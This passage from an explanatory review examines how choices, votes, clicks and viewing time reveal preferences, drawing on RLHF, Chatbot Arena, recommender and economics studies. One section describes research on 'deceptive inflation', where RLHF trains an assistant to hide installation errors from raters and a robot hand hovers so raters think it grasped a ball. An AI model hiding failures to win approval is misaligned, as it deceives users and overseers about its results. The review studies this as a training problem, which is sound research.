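In the first account, people buy the flashy pack only if they don't notice the plain one, while in the second, they buy the plain pack only if they don't notice the flashy one. An economist couldn't tell which is true from sales on ordinary days, however many there were, but could from sales on a day when the plain pack is sold out. Sales of the flashy pack would rise to 90% if people prefer the plain pack and stay at 54% if they prefer the flashy one. Under this model, therefore, economists can use changes in what is on the shelf to identify preferences, even without a record of what buyers noticed.

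A change that affects only attention can do the same. If the shop puts up a sign that makes more people notice the plain pack, the flashy pack loses sales only if people prefer the plain one. Both methods depend on assumptions about attention. A bright pack may distract people from its neighbour. Removing it will then raise the neighbour's sales whatever people prefer, and an economist using the model will wrongly conclude that they prefer the bright pack. The sign must also not change how much people like the peanuts, and one that says "best value" may well do so. Real buyers also have different tastes, so an economist needs more variation, or further assumptions, to work out how many prefer each pack.

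### Answers written for comparison

In RLHF, the answers a rater compares may not include the kind the rater wants. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a chatbot user who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith, while others would prefer a secular one. If the model writes only secular replies, both groups will choose among those, and their votes won't show which raters wanted a reply that drew on their faith.

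To find out how common this is, the researchers surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and chose among four answers to each. The researchers had prepared three of the answers to differ in values, for example one traditional, one secular and one in between. The other main contrast was between *survival* values (economic and physical security) and *self-expression* values (individual autonomy). People varied widely within every country. But when 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all their answers leaned towards secular and self-expression values. The range the models covered matched only 41% of the people surveyed.

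Developers usually get several answers to compare by running a model repeatedly with some randomness in its choice of words. Only 15% of sets of four answers made this way included one that expressed traditional values, and 30% included one that expressed survival values. More randomness didn't reliably help, because different words can express the same values. Asking one model to write four answers at once that represented diverse values raised the figures to 60% and 53%.

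Zhang and colleagues then tried to train models towards each of the four kinds of values, using prompts from PRISM, an earlier collection of conversations about values. With answers sampled in the usual way, even from 21 models, the trained models beat the originals about as often as chance would predict. With the deliberately varied answers, they won about 70–90% of the time. GPT-4o cast the votes, under instructions to favour a given kind of values, and also judged the results. The test therefore shows that the training methods can miss a preference that was built into the votes when the answers are similar. It doesn't measure how well those methods would learn from people.

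The researchers used the same technique to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. At least ten people compared the same answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so analysts can see where people disagreed.

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) provides a way to check what a dataset can reveal. It distinguishes *measurable* preferences, which concern features that differ between the answers in a pair, from *expressed* preferences, which concern features that predict the votes. If the two answers in every pair are equally polite, a preference for politeness is not measurable, even if the raters have one.

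Their method converts each answer in a pair into a long list of numbers that represents its content, then subtracts one list from the other. A small neural network learns 32 recurring kinds of difference for each dataset, of which about four apply to a typical pair. A language model uses examples of each difference to describe it in words, such as "uses emojis", and the researchers discard descriptions that don't fit further examples. These steps don't require votes, so developers can check a set of answers before paying anyone to judge them. Finally, a statistical model estimates how well each difference predicts votes when the two answers are equally long.

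PRISM and Community Alignment both gave raters the same instruction, to start conversations about values, but the answers raters saw varied in different ways. PRISM's answers came from 21 models and differed mostly in style, tone and whether the model would answer at all. Community Alignment's answers came from one model instructed to vary the values, and they differed more in content, such as whether they recommended luxury or budget options. The choice of model and instructions for writing the answers therefore also determines which features an analyst can tell apart.

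Across seven datasets, the features that the method described accounted for about two-thirds of an ordinary reward model's improvement over chance in predicting votes. Some of the expressed preferences were alarming. On LM Arena, refusing a request lowered an answer's win rate by 31 percentage points, and the refused requests were often for toxic content. When Movva and colleagues reversed the votes in 1,000 such pairs, a reward model trained on the data improved from 9% to 46% on a safety test where guessing would score 25%. The reversal overruled the voters' choices, so the improvement is not evidence that they wanted refusals.

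An expressed preference can also depend on which answers happened to be offered. In Community Alignment, emphasising sustainability lowered an answer's win rate by 34 points, although 75% of the raters described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. After reading examples, the researchers concluded that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the prompt. Somebody who wants help with a birthday party may reject an answer about eco-friendly balloons without objecting to sustainability itself. The instruction to write answers with diverse values probably made such answers more common. Varying the answers makes more preferences measurable, but if a feature appears mainly where it is irrelevant, a reward model may learn to penalise it everywhere.

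### Menus that people take as messages

People draw conclusions from the options they are given, so those options may change their preferences as well as what an analyst can infer from their choices. Colantonio, Durkin and colleagues (2021) proposed in *The Intentional Selection Assumption* that people who think somebody selected their options on purpose treat the selection as information about what is worth having.

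The second of two experiments tested this with imaginary newspaper subscriptions. All 97 participants could choose online access for $99 or print and online access together for $125. Two of the three groups also saw a print-only subscription for $125, which is a poor deal because the same money buys both. One of these groups saw it presented as an ordinary offer. The other group read that the newspaper had left it on the website by accident, though they could still buy it.

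| Print-only subscription | Chose online only | Chose print and online | Chose print only | Average importance of print, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offered on purpose | 12 | 18 | 2 | 52 |
| Left there by accident | 23 | 8 | 1 | 31 |
| Not shown | 22 | 11 | – | 32 |

The first two groups had the same options at the same prices, so a model that includes only the choice set predicts the same choices from both. Yet 56% of the first group chose the combined subscription, compared with 25% of the second. Colantonio and colleagues think that people who saw the print-only subscription as a deliberate offer inferred that print was worth paying for. People who saw the accidental offer chose much like those who never saw a print-only subscription.

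The evidence is limited because each group had only about 32 people, nobody spent any money, and the difference was weaker in the first experiment, where online access cost $59. Participants may also have inferred from the story about the website that the newspaper was giving up on print. But that would still be an inference about why the option was there, and an analyst with only the list of options and prices would miss it.

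Inverse propensity weighting assumes that a user would give a film the same rating however it was chosen. This assumption may fail, because someone who believes the service picked the film for them may give it more of a chance than someone who knows it was picked at random. Raters may likewise assume that a developer paired two answers to test a particular difference, and judge them on that difference. The developer could check by telling half the raters that a program had paired the answers at random, and seeing whether their votes differ from the others'.

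## What does a choice show when the chooser knew or noticed too little?

A rater can see two answers side by side and still not notice how they differ. Suppose two answers about a medicine are almost identical, except that one gives ten times the correct dose. Anyone who spots this will choose the other answer, but raters who skim will choose roughly at random, and the vote may be close to even. A Bradley–Terry model will then give the two answers similar scores.

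Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, extends the model to cover this case. The log odds of choosing one answer over another become:

log odds = η + β × Δ

Δ is the true reward difference, which the rater would see after taking in everything relevant. β ≥ 0 is the attention the difference gets. η is a default tendency, such as a habit of picking the first answer or the longer one. If η = 0 and β = 1 for every pair, this is the Bradley–Terry model. Jeon and colleagues' formula also multiplies rewards by β, but their β describes the person, while here β can differ from pair to pair.

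The idea comes from *rational inattention*, an economic theory in which people gather information only while it is worth the effort. β is lower when a difference is harder to check. Xing presents the formula as motivated by this theory, not derived from it.

A nearly even vote can now have several explanations:

| Explanation | Reward difference | Attention | Default | Log odds | Share choosing the first answer |
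|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The answers are close in quality | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 52.5% |
| The first is much better, but the difference is hidden | 2 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.1 | 52.5% |
| The first is worse, but raters lean towards it by habit | −1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 52.5% |

A developer loses little by treating the answers as equal if they really are close, but may be treating an overdose as harmless if the difference is hidden. Xing is most concerned about hidden differences because the errors that matter most for safety are often subtle.

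### Correct majorities, wrong ranking

Uneven attention can make a Bradley–Terry model rank answers wrongly even when the majority is right about every pair. In Xing's example, answers A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and there are no default tendencies. For a small positive ε, the observed log odds are ε for A over B, ε for A over C and 5ε for B over C. Dividing by the reward differences gives attention of ε, ε/2 and 5ε. This might happen if B and C are two versions of the same text, so that C's mistake stands out. A might have a different layout, which makes it harder to compare with either.

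Suppose the developers collect the same number of comparisons for each pair. As with the Borda count, each answer's predicted wins must then equal its real ones. When log odds are small, the probability of winning is about a half plus a quarter of the log odds, so the fitted reward differences for each answer must add up to its observed log odds:

For A: (r_A − r_B) + (r_A − r_C) = ε + ε = 2ε

For B: (r_B − r_A) + (r_B − r_C) = −ε + 5ε = 4ε

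Only differences matter, so we can set r_C to 0. The equations become 2r_A − r_B = 2ε and 2r_B − r_A = 4ε, which give r_A = 8ε/3 and r_B = 10ε/3. The model ranks B first because of B's easy win over C, although A is better than B and most raters who compared the two said so.

The reversal can also occur when ε is larger. If ε is 0.4, A beats each of the others 60% of the time and B beats C 88% of the time. The exact fit gives A about 0.98 and B about 1.11, so the model predicts that B will beat A in 53% of comparisons. Above an ε of about 0.6, A comes first again, because B already beats C nearly every time and can't gain many more wins. The ranking also depends on which pairs the developers compare. Without the comparisons between B and C, A would come first and the other two would tie.

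### The cycle test

Xing gives an exact condition for when a single reward per answer can reproduce the observed log odds. They must add up to zero around every closed loop of comparisons. For a loop from A to B to C and back to A, the reward differences are:

(r_A − r_B) + (r_B − r_C) + (r_C − r_A) = 0

In the example, the log odds around this loop add up to ε + 5ε − ε = 5ε, so no set of rewards fits. Conversely, if the log odds around every loop add up to zero, an analyst can set one answer's reward to zero and find any other answer's reward by adding the log odds along any path between them, because every path gives the same result.

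Low attention doesn't cause a failure if it is equally low for every pair, because it then shrinks all the rewards by the same factor. A failure can occur even when the majorities rank the answers consistently, as in Xing's example, so it doesn't require a cycle in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

The test works only if the comparisons contain loops, as Singh and Davidov (2026) proved for the formal versions they developed in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*. A company that compares each new model only with one standard model will therefore always pass. Singh and Davidov also found cyclic patterns in National Basketball Association results. Those game results don't depend on any rater's attention, so a failed test rules out a single score per item but doesn't show what caused the cycles.

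Passing the test doesn't show that the rewards are right, either. Suppose raters favour a familiar layout out of habit, which adds 1 to the log odds of any answer that has it. If an answer in an unfamiliar layout is better by 1 and attention is 0.5, its log odds are 0.5 × 1 − 1 = −0.5, and the worse answer wins 62% of the time. When the habit adds the same amount in every comparison, the log odds still sum to zero around every loop, and the model includes the habit in the reward.

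### What more labels can and can't do

Xing proves that labels alone can't separate reward, attention and default tendencies. An analyst can choose any rewards and attention levels, then adjust each pair's default to fit the votes. Even without defaults, any rewards that agree with the majority on each pair will fit, because the analyst can set each pair's attention to the log odds divided by the reward difference. The votes in the example fit rewards of 100, 1 and 0 as well as they fit the true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. A larger reward model or more votes of the same kind won't help to choose between them, but data from outside the labels might, such as response times or eye movements.

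Suppose an analyst does know the attention level, and knows that there is no default tendency. They still need many more labels when attention is low. To tell which of two answers is better, with at most a 5% chance of error whichever it is, requires at least this many:

n ≥ 3.24 / (β² × δ²)

Here δ is the size of the reward difference. If δ is 1, the minimum number of labels is about 4 when attention is 1, about 320 when it is 0.1 and about 32,000 when it is 0.01. If attention is zero, no number of labels is enough.

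This matters for developers who try to save money by asking raters about the pairs whose outcomes are hardest to predict. In an ordinary Bradley–Terry model, an evenly split pair gives the most information per label. In Xing's model, that information is multiplied by β², so the developer may pay for thousands of judgements on pairs whose differences raters don't notice.

### Votes on Chatbot Arena

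Xing looked for signs of uneven attention in 57,477 votes on 64 language models from Chatbot Arena (now LM Arena). After removing ties (31% of the votes) and then pairs of models with fewer than 100 remaining votes, Xing had 15,001 votes on 74 pairs among 32 models.

Even the best-fitting set of scores leaves 4.2% of the variation in the log odds unexplained. Chance accounts for some of this, so Xing generated 2,000 artificial datasets from a Bradley–Terry model with the same number of votes for each pair. The unexplained share averaged 2.5% in these datasets and reached 4.2% in fewer than 1% of them. The mismatch is therefore probably real but small. After allowing for chance, using a single score for each model loses about 0.0013 bits of information per vote, out of a possible 1 bit. The evidence for a mismatch is weaker if ties count as half a win for each model.

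The mismatch was largest for coding prompts, as we would expect if raters find code hard to check. But this difference could be due to chance, and there was no excess for mathematics, which can also be hard to check.

Xing acknowledges that combining votes from different people and prompts can produce cyclic patterns too. The two groups of raters in the earlier Borda count example produce nearly the same figures as Xing's example with ε = 0.4, and the Bradley–Terry model puts B first in both. But in Xing's example every rater would prefer A after a careful look, while in the Borda count example 40% of raters like A least. More time to read would help in Xing's example, but the raters in the Borda count example would still disagree.

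*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) challenges the attention explanation with 1.8 million votes from the same leaderboard. Votes between closely related models were more lopsided than the models' scores implied, whereas they should be closer to even if similar answers are harder to tell apart. Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their 7,797 votes without ties, though their results against other models implied 60.3%. Between versions of the same model, the log odds were 1.37 times what the Bradley–Terry model predicted. Counting ties as half wins reduced this ratio to 1.19.

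Bakshi and colleagues suggest that near-copies share most of their features, so voters compare them on the few details that differ. Most people may agree on which of two recordings of the same piece of music is better, while the choice between either recording and a different piece is a matter of taste. We can't tell from the votes whether this explanation is right, because disagreement among voters about features that related models share could have the same effect.

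The result counts against the idea that similarity hides differences, but it doesn't refute Xing's formula, which allows high attention for near-copies, as with B and C above. Because the formula can fit either result, votes can test it only if somebody specifies in advance which pairs will get little attention. Bakshi and colleagues did something like this by sorting the models into families before using any votes. Correcting for the effect moved no model more than three places on the leaderboard, since about 89% of votes compared unrelated models. The correction matters more to a company that uses the scores to judge whether its new version beats the old one.

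### Raters who see only part of what happened

Paying closer attention doesn't help if the relevant fact isn't on the screen. Lang, Foote and colleagues studied this problem in *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), after chatbots had begun to browse the internet and use software tools out of their users' sight. They assume that a rater forms a belief about what happened from what is visible, then chooses based on the rewards expected under that belief, with the usual Bradley–Terry randomness. Ordinary RLHF treats the rater's choice as a judgement of what really happened, so it rewards behaviour that looks good to the rater.

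In one of their examples, an AI assistant has to install two pieces of software, and the rater sees only a log. If the second installation fails, the assistant can leave the error message in the log or hide it. A log without a message could also mean that the assistant never tried. For illustration, suppose a visible failure has a reward of −1, not trying has a reward of 0, and a hidden failure has a reward of −3 because the user will find out too late. A rater who sees no message, and thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure, expects a reward of:

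0.1 × (−3) + 0.9 × 0 = −0.3

This is higher than −1, so the rater prefers the log without a message 67% of the time. As a result, RLHF trains the assistant to hide errors. A rater with the same preferences would prefer the visible error if they thought the chance of a hidden failure was above one in three.

Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*, where the system gets better ratings by making raters overestimate its results. The opposite problem is *overjustification*, where the system makes its results worse in order to give raters a more accurate picture of them. For example, an assistant might fill the log with details the user doesn't want, to show that an installation worked. Lang and colleagues proved that if the behaviour that looks best isn't the best behaviour, a system trained to look best will show at least one of these problems. The proof assumes that what happened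 fully determines what the rater sees.

A developer who knows what the rater believed can interpret the judgement correctly. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) gives the example of a simulated robot hand that raters watched on video. The hand sometimes only hovered in front of a ball, and raters approved because they thought the hand had grasped it. Their approval is evidence that they want the robot to grasp the ball, so the developer should reward grasping and not hovering.

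Knowing the rater's beliefs isn't always enough. In the installation example, let h be the reward of a hidden failure and n the reward of not trying. If the developer knows that a visible failure has a reward of −1, the rater's choices show only that 0.1h + 0.9n = −0.3. The true values, h = −3 and n = 0, satisfy this equation, but so do h = 6 and n = −1, which would make a hidden failure the best result. More judgements of the same two logs can't rule out the second pair.

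A log that leaves the rater with different beliefs would help. Suppose a second log breaks off halfway, and the rater thinks there is a 60% chance that it conceals a failure and a 40% chance that the assistant never tried. If the rater scores this log −1.8, then 0.6h + 0.4n = −1.8, and only h = −3 and n = 0 satisfy both this equation and the earlier one. Lang and Forré prove a general version of this result, which requires the rater's beliefs to vary enough across observations to separate everything the rater cares about.

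Lang and colleagues tested the approach in four simple simulations with artificial raters. Ordinary RLHF never learned the best behaviour, while a version that used the raters' exact beliefs learned it in three of the four. They attributed one of those three successes to luck, because the raters' judgements had not fully determined the rewards. The same problem explained why the version failed in the fourth simulation.

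Developers won't know a rater's exact beliefs. Lang and colleagues proved that small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred rewards, provided that the exact beliefs would have been enough to determine those rewards. But nobody forms beliefs about every step a complex program might have taken. Lang and Forré therefore describe beliefs using a limited number of features, such as whether the robot grasped the ball, and suggest using large AI models to represent them. They have not tested this in practice. *RLHS* (2025) instead has users rate a chatbot's advice after seeing a simulated outcome of their decision, so they don't have to guess whether the advice will work out.

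### When uncertainty makes preferences easier to infer

Missing information has made preferences harder to infer in the cases so far, but *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) showed that uncertainty can also make them easier to infer. If a perfect test shows that a traveller has no disease, nobody would order a quarantine, whatever they think about public health and personal freedom. The decision is no more informative than Squirrel's draws from the all-red box. If the traveller has some symptoms and no test result, people who weigh health and freedom differently may decide differently.

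Their main example is a doctor deciding whether to treat patients for a heart attack. Let c be the loss from treating someone who isn't having one, and 1 − c the loss from failing to treat someone who is. If the probability of a heart attack is q, treating has an expected loss of (1 − q) × c and not treating has an expected loss of q × (1 − c). Treating is better when q is greater than c. A doctor who treats patients only when the probability is at least 20% therefore has a c of 0.2, and regards a missed heart attack as four times as bad as an unnecessary treatment.

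An analyst can find c by looking for the probability at which the doctor starts to treat. If the patients' probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and Russell's formula shows that 74 decisions are enough to find c to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. If nine patients in ten are clear cases and only the tenth is uncertain, it takes about 740. If every case is clear, the analyst can't find c from any number of decisions.

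This doesn't contradict Xing's result, because Laidlaw and Russell assume that the analyst knows the probability of a heart attack given what the doctor observed, and that the doctor uses those observations as well as possible. The doctor's uncertainty then varies between patients in a way the analyst knows, unlike attention in Xing's model. Laidlaw and Russell can partly relax the second assumption. If the analyst knows that the doctor looks only at blood pressure and heart rate, the method works much as before. If the analyst doesn't know which data the doctor ignores, the method can still work under further conditions, but it needs more decisions.

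Unrecorded information is a more serious problem. Suppose a doctor has patients whose records suggest a 20% probability of a heart attack. She can see that they are pale and sweating, correctly puts the probability at 50%, and treats them. An analyst with only the records will conclude that she minds missed heart attacks four times as much as unnecessary treatment, when she minds both equally.

In the tennis study, researchers could infer beliefs because they treated the rewards as known. Rambachan (2022), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, asks what researchers can learn when they know neither a decision maker's preferences nor their private information. Without further assumptions, researchers can't tell whether the person makes mistakes. If a judge releases one defendant and detains another who looks less risky in the recorded data, the judge may have learned something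 in the courtroom, or may care about some characteristic of the defendants for its own sake.

Rambachan assumes that some characteristics affect only the judge's predictions. For example, a judge might be biased by a defendant's race, but consider previous missed court dates only as a sign of whether the defendant will turn up this time. If so, among defendants of the same race, those the judge releases should miss court no more often than those the judge detains would have. Nobody can observe how often detained defendants would have missed court, but Rambachan can put an upper limit on it because cases in New York City reach judges more or less at random. At least 20% of the judges made predictable mistakes by this standard. The conclusion depends on the assumption about preferences, since a judge who wanted to punish past absences could make the same decisions without any mistake.

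The chooser's knowledge may also change while the analyst is watching. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies people who are still learning how to get what they want, so their early choices may be poor guides to their preferences. It proves that some methods can recover these preferences under certain assumptions about how the person improves, and that no such guarantee is possible in other cases.

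When researchers don't know what choosers knew, they can report every set of preferences that fits some possible state of knowledge. Gualdani and Sinha (2019) did this for the 2017 UK general election in *Identification and Inference in Discrete Choice Models with Imperfect Information*. They assumed that voters knew how far they were from each party on a few prominent issues, but might know little about the candidates or the parties' views on technical questions. They estimated voters' preferences under the usual assumption that voters knew all of this, under the assumption that they knew nothing beyond the prominent issues, and with no assumption about what else they knew. Several conclusions that followed from one of the first two assumptions no longer clearly held without it, so the votes alone did not support them.

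## What do clicks and viewing time say about what people want?

People can know exactly what is on offer, pay attention, and still choose something they would rather not have chosen. Many companies rank posts and videos by how likely each user is to click on them or keep watching. These rankings give users what they want only if clicking on or watching something is a good sign of wanting it.

### The smart pantry

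In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) imagine a smart pantry that tracks what its owner eats and orders more of it. It never runs out of milk, and she likes some of the new foods it orders. But she can't resist Doritos, so she used to keep only a few small bags in the house. Since she eats every small bag, the pantry starts to order large ones, and she eats far more than she wants to. The pantry predicts what she will eat very well, which would be enough to get her to eat more but isn't enough to stock the pantry the way she wants.

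They call this an *inversion problem*. The aim depends on somebody's mental state, but the data contain only behaviour, so an analyst has to work back from the behaviour to the mental state. They compare it to sonar, which uses the time a sound takes to come back to work out how far away an object is. If an echo returns after two seconds, the object is 1,500 metres away if sound travels at 1,500 metres per second, but 1,450 metres away if it travels at 1,450. The speed depends on the water's temperature, pressure and salinity. Timing more echoes would make the two-second measurement more precise, but it wouldn't reveal the speed. In the same way, more records of what the owner eats improve predictions of what she will eat, without showing how far that matches what she wants to eat.

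The problem also affects programs that imitate experts. A program trained on radiologists' diagnoses learns the mistakes they make when tired, which may be as much as 25% more common at the end of a shift. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues knew of no such program that accounted for fatigue, and the training data typically don't include how long the radiologist had been working.

### Two selves sharing control

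In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) worked out when more use of a platform means less benefit to the user. They describe a user as two selves: a reflective self, which thinks ahead and decides whether to visit the platform, and an impulsive self, which reacts only to the item on the screen. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user automatically moves on to the next one, so the reflective self can choose to leave only when an item doesn't.

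The model needs four quantities:

- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self, while it still wants more.
- W is the value of what the user could have done with the time instead.
- q is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
- p is the probability that an item appeals to the impulsive self, which they call *moreishness*.

The reflective self benefits from an average of 1 / (1 − q) items, each worth v − W after subtracting the value of the time. Once it has had enough, the impulsive self keeps the user there for another p / (1 − p) items on average, and each of these costs W. The averages for a whole visit are therefore:

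items = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

value = (v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p)

Suppose v is 2 and W is 1. A platform can nearly double the length of a visit in two very different ways:

| Content | q | p | Items per visit | Value per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Holds the reflective self's interest for longer | 0.947 | 0 | 19 | 19 |
| More moreish | 0.9 | 0.9 | 19 | 1 |

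A platform that records only the length of visits can't tell the last two rows apart. If p rises slightly further, above 0.91, the value of a visit becomes negative and the reflective self stops visiting. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that when only moreishness changes, the longest visits are worth nothing to the user. Increasing moreishness lengthens visits as long as they are worth something, so they are longest just before the user quits. The platform would see engagement rise steadily until the user suddenly quit.

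Moreishness isn't always harmful, because content that appeals to impulse may also be more enjoyable. If v is 2 + 0.4p, for example, the value of a visit rises from 10 to 11 as p goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls to 4.6 at p = 0.9.

The model assumes that the reflective self's preferences are the user's real ones, whereas Bernheim and Rangel left open whether the plan or the choice shows what a person really wants when they plan to have fruit and then take chocolate. The model also assumes that users correctly predict how much a visit will be worth. A user who underestimates how tempting the next item will be might keep making visits that leave them worse off, and the platform would then get no warning from people quitting.

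Users who know that a platform learns from them could try to teach it by refusing content they would later regret. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) studies users who control whether they start something but not how long they continue. Suppose a woman wants calm music while she works and plays it for 5 minutes at a time, but songs by her favourite singer distract her and keep her listening for 20. A service that maximises listening time will play her calm music only if she refuses the singer's songs more than three times in four, because accepting a quarter of them would average 5 minutes per offer, the same as calm music. Each time she refuses, she gives up some pleasure now to get better suggestions later. Shirali proved that this is worthwhile only for users who plan far enough ahead. A signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra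 click to show disinterest, can greatly reduce how far ahead they need to plan.

### Rushed choices and biased rankings

Psychologists have found that people often show more prejudice in snap decisions than in slow ones. Agan, Davenport and colleagues therefore predicted in *Automating Automaticity* (2023) that an algorithm would be more biased if it learned from more automatic behaviour. They tested this in two online experiments, one with 981 people whose racial mix roughly matched that of the United States and one with 753 white men.

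Participants chose four films from a list of 42 and would get a link to watch one of them. Each film came with a recommendation from a stranger, whose name suggested a race and gender. The researchers assigned the names at random, so the films recommended by people of the participant's own group were on average no better than the rest. They also randomly gave each participant either 5 or 15 minutes. Those with 5 minutes were told that this was not much and saw a clock counting down in milliseconds. Those with 15 minutes were told that this was plenty and saw a clock counting in minutes.

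The researchers then trained one algorithm on the rushed choices and another on the unhurried ones. Both algorithms ranked films for the same people, whose choices were not in the training data.

| Experiment | Condition | Extra chance of choosing a film recommended by someone of the same group | Extra places the algorithm moved such a film up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed sample | Unhurried | 1.4 percentage points | About 1 |
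| Mixed sample | Rushed | 3.1 percentage points | 2.7 |
| White men | Unhurried | 0.8 percentage points | 1.9 |
| White men | Rushed | 0.5 percentage points | 3.3 |

In both experiments, the algorithm trained on rushed choices favoured the user's own group more. The evidence that people themselves were more biased when rushed is weaker. In the mixed sample, the bias was about twice as large under time pressure, but if the two estimates are about equally precise, chance could explain the difference. Among the white men, neither estimate was statistically distinguishable from zero, and the rushed one was slightly smaller.

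An algorithm can show a clear bias when people's choices hardly do, because it ranks films by their predicted chance of being chosen. Suppose it predicts 19% for a film recommended by someone in the user's own group, and 18% for an otherwise identical film recommended by someone outside it. People would choose the two almost equally often, but the algorithm would always rank the first one higher. Agan and colleagues regard this as a way for algorithms to magnify bias. In the same way, an algorithm can turn a chance difference in its training data into a consistent ranking, so the rankings in the second experiment are not strong evidence that the men were biased.

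### Two Facebook algorithms

Agan and colleagues then compared two Facebook algorithms. News Feed ranks posts, including those from a user's friends, and People You May Know suggests new friends. In a survey of 300 people, users reported taking more care when adding friends than when reacting to posts, by 0.22 standard deviations on a combined scale. The researchers therefore expected more bias in News Feed.

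In the United States, 662 users shared their screens over Zoom while an interviewer recorded the first 60 posts in their feed. The users rated how much they wanted to see each post from a person, on a scale from 1 to 7, and the interviewer noted the poster's apparent race. For 436 of them, the interviewer also recorded the first 60 friend suggestions. The researchers repeated the audit with 200 users in India, comparing Hindus and Muslims. They then estimated how many places higher each algorithm ranked people from the user's own group, after adjusting for the user's ratings:

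| Country | News Feed | People You May Know |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.19 places, give or take 0.4 | No detectable difference, and 0.19 at most |
| India | 1.11 places, give or take 0.8 | About 0.2, not distinguishable from zero, and 0.84 at most |

The difference was only one place in 60, but in the US feeds, posts from the user's own group in the bottom quarter of their ratings still ranked higher than other people's posts in the next quarter up.

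The comparison fits the prediction but can't show that automatic behaviour caused the difference. The researchers had no access to either algorithm, and the two serve different purposes and use different data. News Feed may also prioritise close friends, who may more often belong to the user's own group. Excluding family members didn't change the result much, but that doesn't account for other close relationships.

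The ratings also differed. Users rated how much they wanted to see each post, but for friend suggestions they rated how familiar they were with the person. The friend-suggestion result therefore shows no detectable bias among equally familiar people, but there could still be bias among people the user would equally like to add.

### What users say about their feeds

A more direct test is to compare engagement with what users say they want. In April 2023, Twitter (now X) ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including replying and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes. Randomised experiments at the company had shown that people spent more time on the platform with this kind of ranking than with the newest tweets first, so judging by their behaviour, users preferred it.

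Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, asked 806 US users about the tweets themselves. In February 2023 they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person, and the ten most recent from accounts that the person followed. Participants saw the tweets in random order, without knowing which list each came from. For each tweet, they answered questions about its tone, how it made them feel, and whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it.

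Milli and colleagues report that the tweets the algorithm chose expressed more anger than the most recent tweets, by 0.47 standard deviations. They were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24 standard deviations each, and left readers feeling worse about those opponents, by 0.17 standard deviations.

Users' choice of whom to follow doesn't explain these differences, because the most recent tweets reflect that choice too. The differences could still reflect a preference for the angrier tweets among those available. But users did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm picked, which is evidence against this explanation for political tweets.

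The researchers also built a third timeline from the tweets each user said they valued most. It was less angry, partisan and hostile, but may have contained more tweets that agreed with the user's politics. Nobody used this timeline, so the study can't show whether people would have read it or come back to it.

One possible reason for the mismatch is that different kinds of engagement mean different things. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) surveyed 715 US users of X about their values and used a language model to label the values expressed in posts, such as tradition or caring. Users' own values correlated at 0.30 with those in posts from accounts they followed, but at −0.15 with the values the algorithm promoted.

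Users mostly liked and reposted posts that matched their values, but this pattern was much weaker for replies. Among Democrats, the correlation was 0.41 for reposts, 0.25 for likes and −0.07 for replies. People often reply in order to object, yet X has weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suggest that this could create a loop in which users argue with posts they dislike and then see more of them. They haven't tested this directly, and the evidence on replies is thin. They recorded 961 usable engagements from 149 people, and replies were only 6.8% of engagements.

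In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026), young adults had one minute to scroll through eight Facebook posts and react as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight similar posts, according to how much of each kind they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources but did not engage with them more.

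In interviews, participants also arranged a feed for an imaginary young person. These feeds resembled a popularity ranking less than randomly ordered feeds did, and put more trustworthy sources near the top. They mixed political views about as much as the popularity ranking did, so asking people what they want doesn't always produce a feed that agrees with them.

The study can't show how common the gap is, because its final sample was 20 people and Kim and colleagues deliberately left out those who showed no gap. The one-minute limit also encouraged quick reactions, and arranging a feed for somebody else invites people to say what a feed *should* contain. The interviews are more useful for explaining what a click can mean. For example, one participant liked a single conspiracy post and was then shown many more.

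### Whether to believe what people say

Economists have traditionally trusted choices more than answers to questions. People may say what they think a researcher wants to hear, or describe the person they would like to be. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) adds that the wording of a question can change the answer.

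In the Facebook audit, 44.7% of the ten posts that users rated most highly came from their own group, compared with 50.5% of the first ten posts in their feeds. Among 104 users whose recent activity the researchers recorded, 59.9% of the last ten posts they had reacted to came from their own group. Agan and colleagues think that automatic reactions made the behaviour more biased than the users' considered preferences. But users who preferred their own group and didn't want to admit it would produce the same pattern. Exposure bias may also explain part of the 59.9% figure, because people can react only to posts they see.

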